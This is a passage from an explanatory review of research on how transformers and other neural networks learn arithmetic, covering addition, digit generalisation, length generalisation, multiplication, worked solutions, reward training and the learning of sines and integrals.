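Lee and colleagues explain the sudden jump in accuracy by treating addition as a table with missing entries. The table for the numbers 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries but contains little information. Its row for 28 runs 28, 29, 30 and so on, which is the row 0, 1, 2, … plus 28 times a row of ones. Every other row is also a weighted combination of these two rows, so the table has rank 2. Anyone who knows the two basic rows needs only two entries from another row to fill in the rest. A 100 × 100 table of rank 2 is determined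 by 396 numbers.

Algorithms for completing such tables tend to fail until they have enough entries, then succeed abruptly. The number of entries they need grows roughly with the length of the table's side, not its area. On two-digit addition, the transformer and one of these algorithms both became nearly perfect at around 1,500 examples, or 15% of the table. This match suggests that accuracy jumps when the examples contain enough information to determine the rest of the table.

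However, the transformer can add numbers that never appear in training, which the algorithm can't. The row and column for such a number are empty, and the algorithm can't fill them in from rank alone. The researchers removed 500 randomly chosen numbers from the training data, about half of those available. The model trained on reversed answers still got 100% of the sums with missing numbers right. It had seen the digits of those numbers in other numbers, and evidently used them.

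The task was harder when a digit was missing from only one place. In separate experiments, the researchers left the digit 5 out of the units, tens or hundreds place but kept it in the other two. The table gives the accuracy on sums with a 5 in the place it was left out of.

| Place without a 5 in training | Reversed answers | Normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 66% | 76.7% |
| Tens | 94.2% | 78.5% |
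| Hundreds | 85.5% | 83.5% |
| None (for comparison) | 99.9–100% | 87.5–91.8% |

A person who knows how 5 behaves in the tens would not need to learn it again for the units. The model had partly made this connection, since it did better than guessing the units digit, which would be right only about one time in ten. Lee and colleagues suggest that the units were the worst place to leave out a digit because mistakes there also affect the carries. The model trained on normal answers was worse at addition overall, but it lost only 11 points when 5 was left out of the units, compared with 34 for the reversed format. Near-perfect accuracy on ordinary held-out sums therefore did not guarantee that the model treated a digit the same way in every column.

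### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, trained models on arithmetic without the number zero. They generated problems with two to four single-digit numbers and plus or minus signs, such as 4+9−8+8=13. The 10,000 training problems never had a zero in the question or as the whole answer. The digit 0 did appear at the end of answers such as 10, and made up 2.5% of the tokens the models learned to predict. The researchers then tested the models on problems like 3−3 and 2+6+0.

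The researchers compared four transformers. Two started from random weights, one with 800,000 of them and the other with 124 million, the size of GPT-2. The other two, both of the larger size, had first trained on web text. For one of these, the researchers had removed all documents with mathematical symbols from the text and rewritten numbers as words. All four models learned the arithmetic without zero, but none generalised to problems with zero, even after 50,000 training steps. Two open models with a billion weights, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, did no better when the researchers gave them new tokens for the digits and signs so that they could not use the arithmetic they had already learned.

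The training data contained a little information about zero. A learner could notice that 14 is ten more than 4 and infer that 10 is ten more than something written 0. It could also notice that 5−3, 4−3 and 2−3 give 2, 1 and −1, with a gap at 3−3. In the run whose errors the researchers analysed, 59% of the wrong answers to problems whose answer was zero were −1, a neighbour of the missing number. When zero appeared in the question, most wrong answers were what the model would have given if the zero had been a 4 or a 5.

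Adding a few problems with zero to the training set changed this. The researchers tried between 1 and 1,024 of them. With 64, or 0.64% of the data, the model pretrained on text without mathematics got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it exceeded 90%. The model without pretraining also improved, but pretraining reduced the number of examples needed for the same accuracy by an average of 48.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 56% over five random starts.

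It is unclear what the text contributed. The filter kept dates, times and number words, so the model may have learned something about quantity from the text, even if not about written sums. Zeng and colleagues asked whether the model transfers a concept such as "nothing" to the new symbol, but did not test this.

The researchers also repeated the experiment for each digit from 1 to 9, leaving out examples of that digit instead of zero. The model did best when 4, 5 or 6 was missing, less well with 2, 3, 7 or 8, and worst with 0, 1 or 9. In base 8, where the highest digit is 7, the hardest were 0, 1 and 7, so the difficulty comes from being at the end of the range rather than from the symbol 9 itself.

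The errors suggest that the model interpolated, estimating a missing digit's value from the values around it. When 5 was missing, 80% of the errors on questions containing it would have been correct answers with a 6 in its place. When 7 was missing, 89% would have been correct with a 6. The model stores each digit as a list of numbers, and the lists for the middle digits, which have neighbours on both sides, resembled those of more digits than the lists for 0 and 9 did. Zeng and colleagues offer this as initial evidence, since they did not alter the lists to see whether the errors changed. If they are right, the model placed an unfamiliar digit roughly among the others but did not work out its exact value.

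### Numbers longer than any in training

The rule for carrying is the same for three digits as for three hundred, so a model that has fully learned it should correctly add numbers with more digits than any in training, an ability called length generalisation. The models that Lee and colleagues trained lacked this ability. One trained on sums of one- and three-digit numbers with reversed answers could not add two-digit or four-digit numbers. Another trained on sums of up to seven digits failed at eight, and one trained on ten-digit binary numbers failed at eleven. The researchers concluded that the models had learned more than a list of answers but less than a flexible algorithm.

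The failure on two-digit numbers may come from the spacing between digits. To add the units, a model has to find the last digit of each number. These digits are four characters apart in "128+367=" and two apart in "8+7=", because the distance is always one more than the length of the second number. Every sum with a two-digit second number has a distance of three, which never occurs in training sums that contain only one- and three-digit numbers.

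He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, give a general version of this explanation. A learner that bases its decisions on position meets new position values whenever the input gets longer, and its training doesn't determine how it responds to them. They connect this to the philosopher Saul Kripke's imaginary operation "quus", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

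One remedy is to mark which digits belong together. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) writes all three numbers in a sum backwards and gives each digit a label for its place. In "821+763=594", which is 128+367 in reverse, the digits 8, 7 and 5 share the label 1, and the digits 2, 6 and 9 share the label 2. If the count always started at 1, a model trained on short numbers would never see high labels, so the paper starts it at a random point between 1 and 100 in each batch of training examples.

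Models trained this way on numbers of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums, five times the training length. The previous best method worked only up to 2.5 times the training length. Giving the model repeated access to the question and reusing the same layers several times raised average accuracy on longer sums from 92.9% to 99.1%. An older method marked each digit's position with a letter before it, but its results depended heavily on the random start, with some models nearly perfect at 100 digits and others getting nothing right at 90. The labels of McLeish and colleagues gave consistent results over three runs, although they stop helping once the numbers need labels beyond those used in training.

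In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer with 14 million weights and no position labels on two million reversed sums of up to 16 digits. It could already answer many 17-digit sums, so they had it answer 50,000 of those and trained it further on its own answers, without checking them against an answer key. They repeated this with one more digit each time, and the model was still nearly perfect at 100 digits.

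The model needed more help with sums in normal order. It started with numbers of up to 10 digits, but it was soon training on its own wrong answers, and its accuracy collapsed. The wrong answers were often too short, so the researchers discarded any answer noticeably shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits. A small transformer trained on sums in normal order can therefore exceed the 85% accuracy at which the earlier experiments plateaued.

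Ordinary transformers still don't work reliably on inputs much longer than those they were trained on. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), large increases in length remain difficult even with carefully tuned position encodings. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) describes the same difficulty in binary addition without index hints.

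The longest sums of 2026 come from networks with a different design. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to move around an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training data was 250 recordings of a program adding numbers of up to three digits by the school method. The recordings included every symbol the program read or wrote and every move it made, but not its internal state, such as whether it was carrying. The best networks added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested, without error. For two numbers made up entirely of nines, this took 50 million correct steps in a row. The researchers also extracted simple programs from the trained networks and proved that these add numbers of any length correctly.

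He and Wu also separated the memory from the rule for using it. They designed a memory that lets the network check only whether two positions are the same, not which position it is at, and trained only the part that controls this memory. After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the network solved a binary addition task on which standard transformers fail at greater lengths. They calculated that every case a suitable procedure for binary addition must handle already occurs in inputs of up to nine symbols. *NCPU* (2026) describes a similar effect in networks that compute on a grid of cells. Networks trained on two-digit binary numbers became less accurate as the test numbers grew longer. When the training numbers had three or more digits, accuracy no longer depended on how much longer the test numbers were.

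On bare sums, the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that applies the same local operation all along its input, has handled the longest numbers. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), an earlier paper by Papazov and colleagues, reports that the network learned binary arithmetic from questions and answers alone, with numbers of up to 20 digits, and that a few runs handled numbers of 2,000 digits. Yet all the trained networks failed on some highly regular examples with only a few digits. Random test sums rarely contain such patterns.

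### How much of the rule the designers supply

All of these methods gave the network something besides sums and answers.

| Experiment | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers added well | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2023), normal order | 7 digits | 7 digits | A balanced choice of sums |
| McLeish and colleagues | 20 digits | About 100 digits | The place of every digit, and reversed numbers |
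| Lee and colleagues (2025), reversed | 16 digits | 100 digits | Reversed numbers and a schedule of longer sums |
| Lee and colleagues (2025), normal order | 10 digits | 70 digits | The schedule and a filter for short answers |
| Neural GPU | 20 binary digits | 2,000 binary digits in a few runs | One local operation for every position |
| Papazov and colleagues | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | Every visible step of the school method |

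Place labels and reversed answers put in part of the rule for addition by hand. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author of both papers by Lee and colleagues, divides addition into lining up the digits, adding within each column and passing the carry along. Place labels line up the digits for the model, and reversed answers make carrying much easier, but neither supplies the fact that 8 + 7 is 15. McLeish and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of addition and subtraction, and the same labels let the models extend both operations to longer numbers. The labels therefore supply place value, not addition itself. Children get comparable help when they learn to write sums in columns and start from the right.

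Self-training gives the model less help. It doesn't show which digits belong together, and its filter relies only on the expectation that longer sums have longer answers. The recordings used by Papazov and colleagues give the most help because they demonstrate the whole procedure. Their network still had to learn when to carry, but it didn't have to discover the procedure on its own.

AdderBoard, a contest that Papailiopoulos runs, shows how small a learned rule can be. Entrants try to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. One entry with 62 weights learned to do this from data and got every test sum right. At 32 bits per weight, it could store fewer than 60 ten-digit answers, so it can't be using a list of memorized sums. But its designers made the task easier by deciding in advance to place the ten digits along an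 arc, which only three weights can describe.

People who set the weights directly need even fewer of them, and their smallest entry has 10. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that an AI agent took eight minutes to design a five-weight transformer that got all 10,010 test sums right. The difference between 5 and 62 weights gives some idea of how much easier it is to write the rule down than to find it by training. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an agent that wrote addition into the weights of pretrained models. The altered models answered every test sum correctly up to 30 digits, although the agent could try them only on numbers of up to 12 digits. One of the models, fine-tuned on the same practice material instead, became less accurate as the numbers grew.

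Even recordings of every visible step don't rule out a false method. Papazov and colleagues built one for binary addition that reproduces every step of the correct method on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones. It needs 14 internal states, while the correct method needs 11. Some of their networks had room for 22 or 33 states, enough for either method, and in five of the six set-ups of this size training still led to addition that worked on 5,000-digit numbers. The researchers don't yet know what in the training favoured the correct method over a false one that fitted the data equally well.

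## Does it matter whether the answers show their working?

The recordings that Papazov and colleagues used are an extreme kind of worked solution, since they contain every visible move of the school method. Lee and colleagues tried less extreme versions on their small transformer for three-digit sums. In the short version, the solution to 128+367 lists the digit and carry for each column, starting with the units (5 carry 1, 9 carry 0, 4 carry 0), and then gives 495. The detailed version also includes each calculation, such as 8+7+0=15, and the digits still to be added.

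The model needed about 1,000 detailed solutions to learn to add perfectly, or about 2,000 short ones. When it was trained on answers alone, with the digits reversed, it needed more than twice as many examples as with short solutions. But each worked solution is much longer than a bare answer, and the researchers note that including the steps may not reduce the amount of training data needed when it is measured in tokens.

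Worked solutions also made it easier to extend addition to longer numbers. The researchers took models that could add three-digit numbers and trained them further on only four-digit addition. The model trained on bare answers in normal digit order lost the ability to add shorter numbers, while the model trained on detailed solutions learned four-digit addition and could still add shorter numbers, apart from a brief dip in accuracy at three digits.

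### Whether the model uses the steps

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model needs correct steps by randomizing the digits, the carries, or both in the short solutions while keeping the final answers correct. The model needed more examples but still reached full accuracy. It can therefore use the information in correct steps to learn faster, but it can also learn to add while ignoring the steps.

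The random steps may even have helped. The final answers were in normal digit order, and the same model levelled off at just over 85% when trained on bare answers in that order. Extra tokens of any kind give a transformer more positions at which to calculate before it produces the first digit of the answer. But the bare sums also lacked an end marker, which could explain some of the difference.

Reversed bare answers contain a little working, because each digit helps the model find the next carry. Lee and colleagues replaced the first two digits of such answers with random ones and had the model write the third. That digit was exactly right 81% of the time and never off by more than 1, the size of a carry. The model was evidently adding that column's digits correctly and using its earlier output only for the carry.

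Some steps are more useful than others. For subtraction, one set of solutions began by comparing the two numbers and swapping them if the second was larger. The other set subtracted column by column and corrected the result at the end, so that 128−367 became −300+61=−239. The model did considerably worse with the first method, though it is more familiar to people, mostly because the model misjudged which number was larger. Comparing two numbers takes only one written step but depends on several digits at once.

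### Why the middle digits of a product are hardest

Multiplication has this difficulty in almost every column. Number the places from 0 for the units, and let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers. The total for place k is

tₖ = (the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁,

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the place before. The last digit of tₖ goes into the answer, and the rest carries over. For 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the calculation runs as follows.

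| Place | Products of digits | Carry in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tens | 3×5 + 1×1 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Thousands | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| Ten thousands | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×0 + 3×5 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| Millions | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| Ten millions | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

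The first and last digits are easy. The last depends on only one product of two digits, and rounding to 8,000 × 5,000 = 40 million is enough to get the first. Neither shortcut works for the middle digits. The ten-thousands digit, for example, depends on 13 of the 16 products, three in its own column and ten through the carry.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with all numbers written backwards. When the answers showed no working, the model learned the units, tens and leading digit of the product almost immediately and the hundreds later, but it never mastered the other four digits. It got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and a 12-layer model did no better.

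The score was about 1% on the training questions too, so the network had neither learned to multiply nor memorised its examples. The modular networks, by contrast, fitted their training data easily, even when the answers in it were wrong. Extending training to 60 passes through the data didn't help. Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with two billion weights that levelled off at 95%, so a much larger or pretrained model may score higher.

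### Taking the steps away during training

The same small network got all 1,000 held-out products right, without writing any steps, when the researchers began its training with worked solutions and gradually removed the steps. For 12 × 34, the worked solution lists 48 (12 × 4), then 360 (12 × 30), then the running total of 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of every solution, until only the question and the answer remained. The network reached its perfect score after 13 passes.

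By then, its training data had the same form as the data the other network had failed on. A two-layer network can therefore do four-digit multiplication without written steps, but ordinary training on bare answers doesn't produce the weights it needs. Doshi and colleagues had found a similar gap when they set weights by hand for polynomials that networks could not learn through training.

Bai and colleagues then examined how the successful network multiplies. In the first layer, each attention head reads one digit from each number and stores information about the pair at an earlier position in the text. The second layer retrieves the pairs needed for the current digit. The researchers could read off the column total tₖ from the network's internal signals at that point far more accurately than in the failed network. The successful network also represented the digits 0 to 9 with a few sines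 and cosines, much as the modular networks do, while the failed one showed no obvious pattern.

If the network failed because it wasn't tracking the column total, then training it to do so should be enough. The researchers kept the bare answers but added a second training target, which required two attention heads to predict the total, tₖ, at each digit. Accuracy rose to 99%, which strongly supports their diagnosis. But the network didn't learn from answers alone, because the second target gave it intermediate results that never appear in the text.

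The cause of the difficulty is disputed. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes it to writing digits in a line, which separates digits that need to be combined. When the products of digits are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights is enough. But the grid already determines which digits to multiply, so it supplies part of the method, as place labels do for addition.

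### Shortcuts for single digits

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found the same pattern in larger, pretrained models and concluded that the models don't learn an algorithm for multiplication. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 64,800 products of numbers with three to five digits. Accuracy was above 95% for the first and last digits of the answer but fell to about 10% in the middle, which is no better than guessing.

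To explain this, Deng and colleagues measured how well a few digits of the question predict each digit of the answer. They set all the other digits to zero, multiplied, and checked how often that digit of the answer came out right. Two digits are always enough for the units, since 27 × 38 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 does. No small selection works well for the middle digits. The models' accuracy followed the same U-shape as these scores. The researchers infer that a model first learns the shortcuts that need the fewest digits and adds more complicated ones only when the simpler ones still leave errors.

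This account of how training on bare answers begins is plausible, and it agrees with the order in which Bai and colleagues saw models learn the digits. The claim that models learn no algorithm is harder to accept in general. The evidence for it is a match between two curves, not an examination of the models' internal computations. And the network that Bai and colleagues trained by removing steps does appear to combine the right products in the right columns.

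Deng and colleagues also compared ways of writing out the steps, apparently on two-digit numbers. Egyptian multiplication, for example, works by doubling. Because 13 = 1 + 4 + 8, 13 × 12 becomes 12 + 48 + 96. The third column of the table gives the average uncertainty, in bits, about the result of a step.

| Method in the solution | Steps | Uncertainty per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare answer) | 1 | 11.1 | 73.1% |
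| Standard multiplication | 3 | 7.8 | 86.3% |
| Repeated addition | 3 | 5.8 | 91.3% |
| Lattice method | 5 | 5.1 | 94.4% |
| Egyptian multiplication | 8 | 3.2 | 98.3% |

Standard multiplication and repeated addition have the same number of steps, but their scores differ by five points, so the number of steps isn't all that matters. As with subtraction, the model did best when each step was easy to predict.

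### Learning a written procedure from scratch

Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, used a teaching method from Indonesian schools that works from left to right, as a language model writes, and corrects earlier digits when a carry arises. For 128+367, it gives 4, then 48, then 495, because 8+7=15 puts a 5 in the last place and raises the earlier 8 to a 9. They trained a transformer with 86 million weights from scratch on 90,000 solutions written out in Indonesian. The problems covered all four operations on numbers of up to three digits and were less than 5% of all such problems. The model solved over 80% of held-out problems correctly.

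The model learned the order of the steps before it could carry them out correctly. Early in training, blocking its access to the step it needed next hurt performance more than blocking an irrelevant one, so it was already following the procedure. But it got many of the small sums and products within the steps wrong. Accuracy on whole problems rose from under 10% to about 60% as these errors became rarer.

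Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare the later stage to mental arithmetic, in which the model recalls small results instead of calculating them. Their evidence is that the correct digit became easier to detect in the model's last layers just before the model wrote it. This is weak evidence of recall, because we would expect the same of any model about to write the correct digit, whether it recalled or calculated it. They also don't show that the written solutions became shorter. The steps the model supposedly skips are internal, whereas Bai and colleagues removed written steps and showed that the network could do without them.

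### Why a model that never succeeds learns nothing from rewards

In the experiments so far, the researchers wrote the steps. In reinforcement learning, where the answer serves only as a reward, the model has to write its own. A common method has the model make several attempts at a question, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and gives each attempt a score of

reward − average reward of the group.

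Training then makes attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If two of eight attempts are right, those two score 0.75 and the other six score −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is 0 and the question doesn't change the model. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms this for four such methods. Every score is also 0 when all eight attempts are right. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), rewards had no effect on a model that had already reached full accuracy.

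In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied what happens when every attempt fails. Their small pretrained model never found the path it was asked to find through a star-shaped network of ten arms, each ten points long. Standard reward training failed, and so did three methods meant to help when rewards are rare, for instance by crediting useful intermediate steps. Two of these methods judge a step by whether attempts that continue from it succeed, which gives no information if none do.

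Adding easier problems worked without any change to the training method. When half of the problems had five arms of five points, the model eventually learned the hard ones too. But easy problems helped only if they required the same strategy as the hard ones. When the easy problems had two long arms, the model learned to check only two branches, and when they had five very short arms, it learned to look up the answer without searching. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) similarly shows in theory that, on a task of following a chain of links to its end, rewarding only the final answer can produce step-by-step work, but only with the right training data.

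### How rewards can make rare worked solutions common

Worked solutions can give a model its first successes even when they are a small part of its training data. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers from scratch to multiply 50 numbers, each 1 or −1. A quarter of the answers showed the running product after each number, and the rest gave only the result. After millions of examples, the model's most probable answer still gave only the result and was no more accurate than guessing. Rewarding correct results then raised accuracy to 100% almost immediately, and the answers grew from one symbol to 50.

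The model had already learned to produce correct worked solutions, but it wrote them only about a quarter of the time, as often as they occurred in its data. Let p be the share of worked solutions. These are always right, while the bare answers are right half the time, so in the simplest version of reward training the share among rewarded answers is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

Training on the rewarded answers raises p from 25% to 40%, then to 57% and 73%. Once p exceeds one third, the model writes a worked solution by default. The threshold is one third because worked solutions begin with the first number, and half of the bare answers happen to begin with the same symbol. After writing that symbol, the model is more likely to continue than to stop if p > (1 − p)/2, which simplifies to p > 1/3.

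Tsilivis and colleagues found the same effect in multiplication. They trained transformers from scratch on 808,000 examples, only some of which showed the steps of long multiplication. With steps in 25% of the examples, a model for five-digit numbers got almost every problem wrong when it gave its most probable answer, but training with rewards raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. The model had already learned the method from the worked solutions, though someone who tested only its most probable answers might conclude that it had discovered multiplication through trial and error. With seven-digit numbers and steps in only 10% of the examples, the models never learned the worked solutions, and rewards couldn't help.

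### Whether rewards create new skills

Rewards can clearly make a model use more often a method it already has. Researchers disagree about whether rewards can also produce a method the model didn't have before, and much of the debate is about combinations of known skills.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a language model a set of functions that change strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. For instance, if one function reversed a word and the next doubled its last letter, "cat" would become "tacc". The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised and chains of more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task for which the model already had the basic skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues report that rewarding the model for applying single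 functions improved only that skill, so the rewarded problems had to require combining functions.

An arithmetic experiment gives some support to this view. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 27 from 2, 3 and 7 with (2 + 7) × 3. After reward training, the model could handle more numbers than it had practised with and expressions of unfamiliar shapes, though some deeply nested ones remained difficult. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), rewards taught a model to combine facts it had stored with facts in the question, but only if it had first mastered each skill separately. With supervised training on the combined task, accuracy was 90% on familiar facts and reasoning paths but 18% on new ones.

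In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models that learned two mathematical skills through rewards usually failed on problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) controlled more closely which methods a model had learned. It used arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers renamed, so that the model could rely less on its pretraining. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model first trained on 2,048 worked solutions with two to five operations. These worked forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or were a mixture of the two. The model was then trained with rewards on problems with six to nine operations.

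| Methods in the worked solutions | Accuracy on 6–9 operations before rewards | After rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both methods learned to pick the right one for each problem. The other two never developed the method they lacked, although the backwards model's score on problems suited to its own method rose from 39% to 96%. This improvement required rewarding harder problems. When the rewarded problems had only two to five operations, both single-method models got slightly worse on longer ones.

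Krishnamurthy and colleagues also rewarded the model for solving chains of three to five problems, each using the answer to the one before. The model improved substantially if its worked solutions had included chains of two, and not at all otherwise. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues. The difficulty of the rewarded problems may partly explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues rewarded chains of two, which a model might occasionally get right by luck. A model that has never linked two problems may fail every chain of three to five, and so get no reward to learn from.

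## Can trigonometry be learned from values and solved exercises?

Multiplication is hard to learn from answers alone, but schools teach a procedure that breaks it into one-digit steps, and there is no such procedure for the sine. A model could also learn parts of trigonometry separately: values such as sin 0.5, identities such as sin²x + cos²x = 1, and problems about triangles. The evidence for each part comes from different models.

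### Sines to four decimal places

Lee and colleagues also trained the small transformer from their addition experiments to compute sines. The inputs were angles in radians between −π/2 and π/2 (−90° to 90°), cut to four decimals, as in sin(1.0313)=0.8579. After training from scratch on 10,000 examples that gave only the angle and its sine, the model got every digit right for 35% of held-out angles.

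The researchers also tried worked solutions based on the Taylor series,

sin x = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + …,

where 3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and so on. For 1.0313, the solution lists the running totals 0.8484, 0.8581, 0.8578 and 0.8578. Written steps had helped a great deal with addition, but they brought little improvement here. Lee and colleagues point out that each step involves raising a four-decimal number to a power, which may be no easier than finding the sine. Rounding is a further problem. The worked solution for 1.0313 ends one unit lower in the last decimal place than the bare answer, and two other examples in the paper are off by two units. A model that reproduced these solutions perfectly would still get the last digit wrong.

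Accuracy depends heavily on how large an error counts as correct. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a pretrained OpenAI model, on 1,000 examples and reported its accuracy at several tolerances. The table shows the results for Davinci, the largest version they used. The last column estimates the score of a method that uses no trigonometry and just repeats the sine of the nearest training angle.

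| Largest error allowed | Bare values | Taylor steps | Copying the nearest known value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 10.3% | about 6% |
| 0.0005 | 35.9% | 29.7% | about 50% |
| 0.005 | 85.5% | 72.8% | about 98% |

Copying the sine of the nearest training angle does well because there are only 31,415 possible inputs. The nearest of 1,000 random training angles is about 0.0016 away on average, and the sine never changes by more than the angle does. Copying would therefore score higher than Davinci's 85.5%. The Taylor steps reduced accuracy at every tolerance, both for Davinci and for the two smaller versions of GPT-3.

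The model trained from scratch had ten times as many examples, covering more than a quarter of all possible inputs. About half of the held-out angles were only 0.0001 away from a training angle. Copying the answer for the nearest training angle would be within 0.0005 more than 95% of the time and exactly right about a quarter of the time. The model was exactly right 35% of the time, so it probably did more than copy, but a rough curve through the known points could explain the difference. The model also generated its digits partly at random instead of always taking the most probable one, which may have lowered its exact score.

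The model's errors also fit this explanation. It did best near zero, where sin x is almost equal to x, so repeating the input gives nearly the right answer. It improved again where the sine is close to 1 or −1. The curve is almost flat there, so all 141 inputs from 1.5567 to 1.5707 have the same answer, 0.9999.

The experiment shows that a small transformer can learn roughly the shape of the sine curve from values alone. The training and test angles all came from the same half-turn, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned that the sine repeats.

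### Angles outside the training range

The sine repeats every 2π, so anyone who knows its values over one full turn knows them all. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that common kinds of neural network can't extend the sine beyond their training range in this way. The proof covers networks that take x as a single number and pass it through layers of neurons. The most common type of neuron, ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph consists of two straight pieces. The graph of a ReLU network therefore has a limited number of bends and continues in a straight line after the last one. The output of a network built from tanh neurons, another common type, levels off to a constant. Neither network can keep oscillating, however well it fits the sine within the training range.

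Ziyin and colleagues proposed replacing these functions with x + sin²x, which they call Snake. A network using Snake continued the sine beyond its training data at the correct frequency, although the height of the waves was slightly off. In *FAN*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) had part of each layer calculate sines and cosines. Their network also continued periodic functions well outside the training range, while ordinary networks, including a transformer, failed. In both cases the designers supplied a function that repeats, and training only had to adjust it to the data.

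Even finding the right period can be difficult. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) ranks three tasks from easiest to hardest: fitting a periodic signal, continuing it, and continuing it when the network must also learn the period. Models that succeeded at one level tended to fail or struggle at the next.

A language model reads an angle as a string of digits, so the proof about straight lines doesn't apply to it directly. But *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that transformers that read digits also have trouble with unfamiliar periods. The models had to add two repeating sequences of digits place by place, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, 1, 2, 3 repeated and 1, 2 repeated add up to 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5. The sequences in the training data repeated every 4 to 14 digits. A seven-layer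 transformer got 99.9% of the digits right for combinations of periods it had trained on, 57.2% for withheld combinations within the same range, and 32.7% when a period fell outside that range. The task involves no angles, so these results are only indirect evidence about the sine.

Liu and colleagues did find a kind of repetition that transformers handle well. Given 9558849558849, in which the block 955884 repeats, a model has to continue with 55884955884. With a position encoding that records how far apart two tokens are, a transformer could also do this for blocks of seven digits, a length missing from its training data. It only has to copy the digit from one block earlier, whereas it can't get the sine of a new angle by copying from its input.

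The networks that learn modular addition never have to handle inputs outside the training range, because their tables contain every number from 0 to p − 1.

### Integrals without the rules of calculus

Identities belong to symbolic mathematics, where the answer is a formula. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a six-layer transformer to find integrals. The integral of a function is another function whose slope at every point equals the first function's value there. For example, the integral of cos x is sin x, because the slope of the sine curve at x is cos x. The model trained only on functions paired with their integrals, without the rules students learn for finding them.

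Derivatives are much easier to find than integrals, so the researchers made 40 million question-and-answer pairs by working backwards. They generated random functions, had a program calculate each one's derivative, and used the derivative as the question and the original function as the answer. For example, the question 2x cos(x²) has the answer sin(x²). They made another 20 million pairs by having existing software integrate random functions, and 20 million more by combining known pairs.

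On held-out questions made in the same way as its training data, the model's first answer was right 94% to 98% of the time. On 500 problems made by working backwards, it scored 98.4%, while the commercial program Mathematica scored 84% with a 30-second limit on each. This comparison favoured the model because it had trained on problems from the same generator. A model trained only on problems made by working backwards solved just 27.5% of those made by integrating random functions, even with 50 attempts at each. A model trained only on problems made by integrating random functions scored 17.2% on those made by working backwards.

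The experiment also says less about identities than its subject suggests. Lample and Charton simplified the expressions before training, replacing cos²x + sin²x with 1, for example. The model therefore had little need to learn the best-known identity in trigonometry. One of their examples looks at first like a use of another identity. The function

x²(tan²x + 1) + 2x tan x + 1

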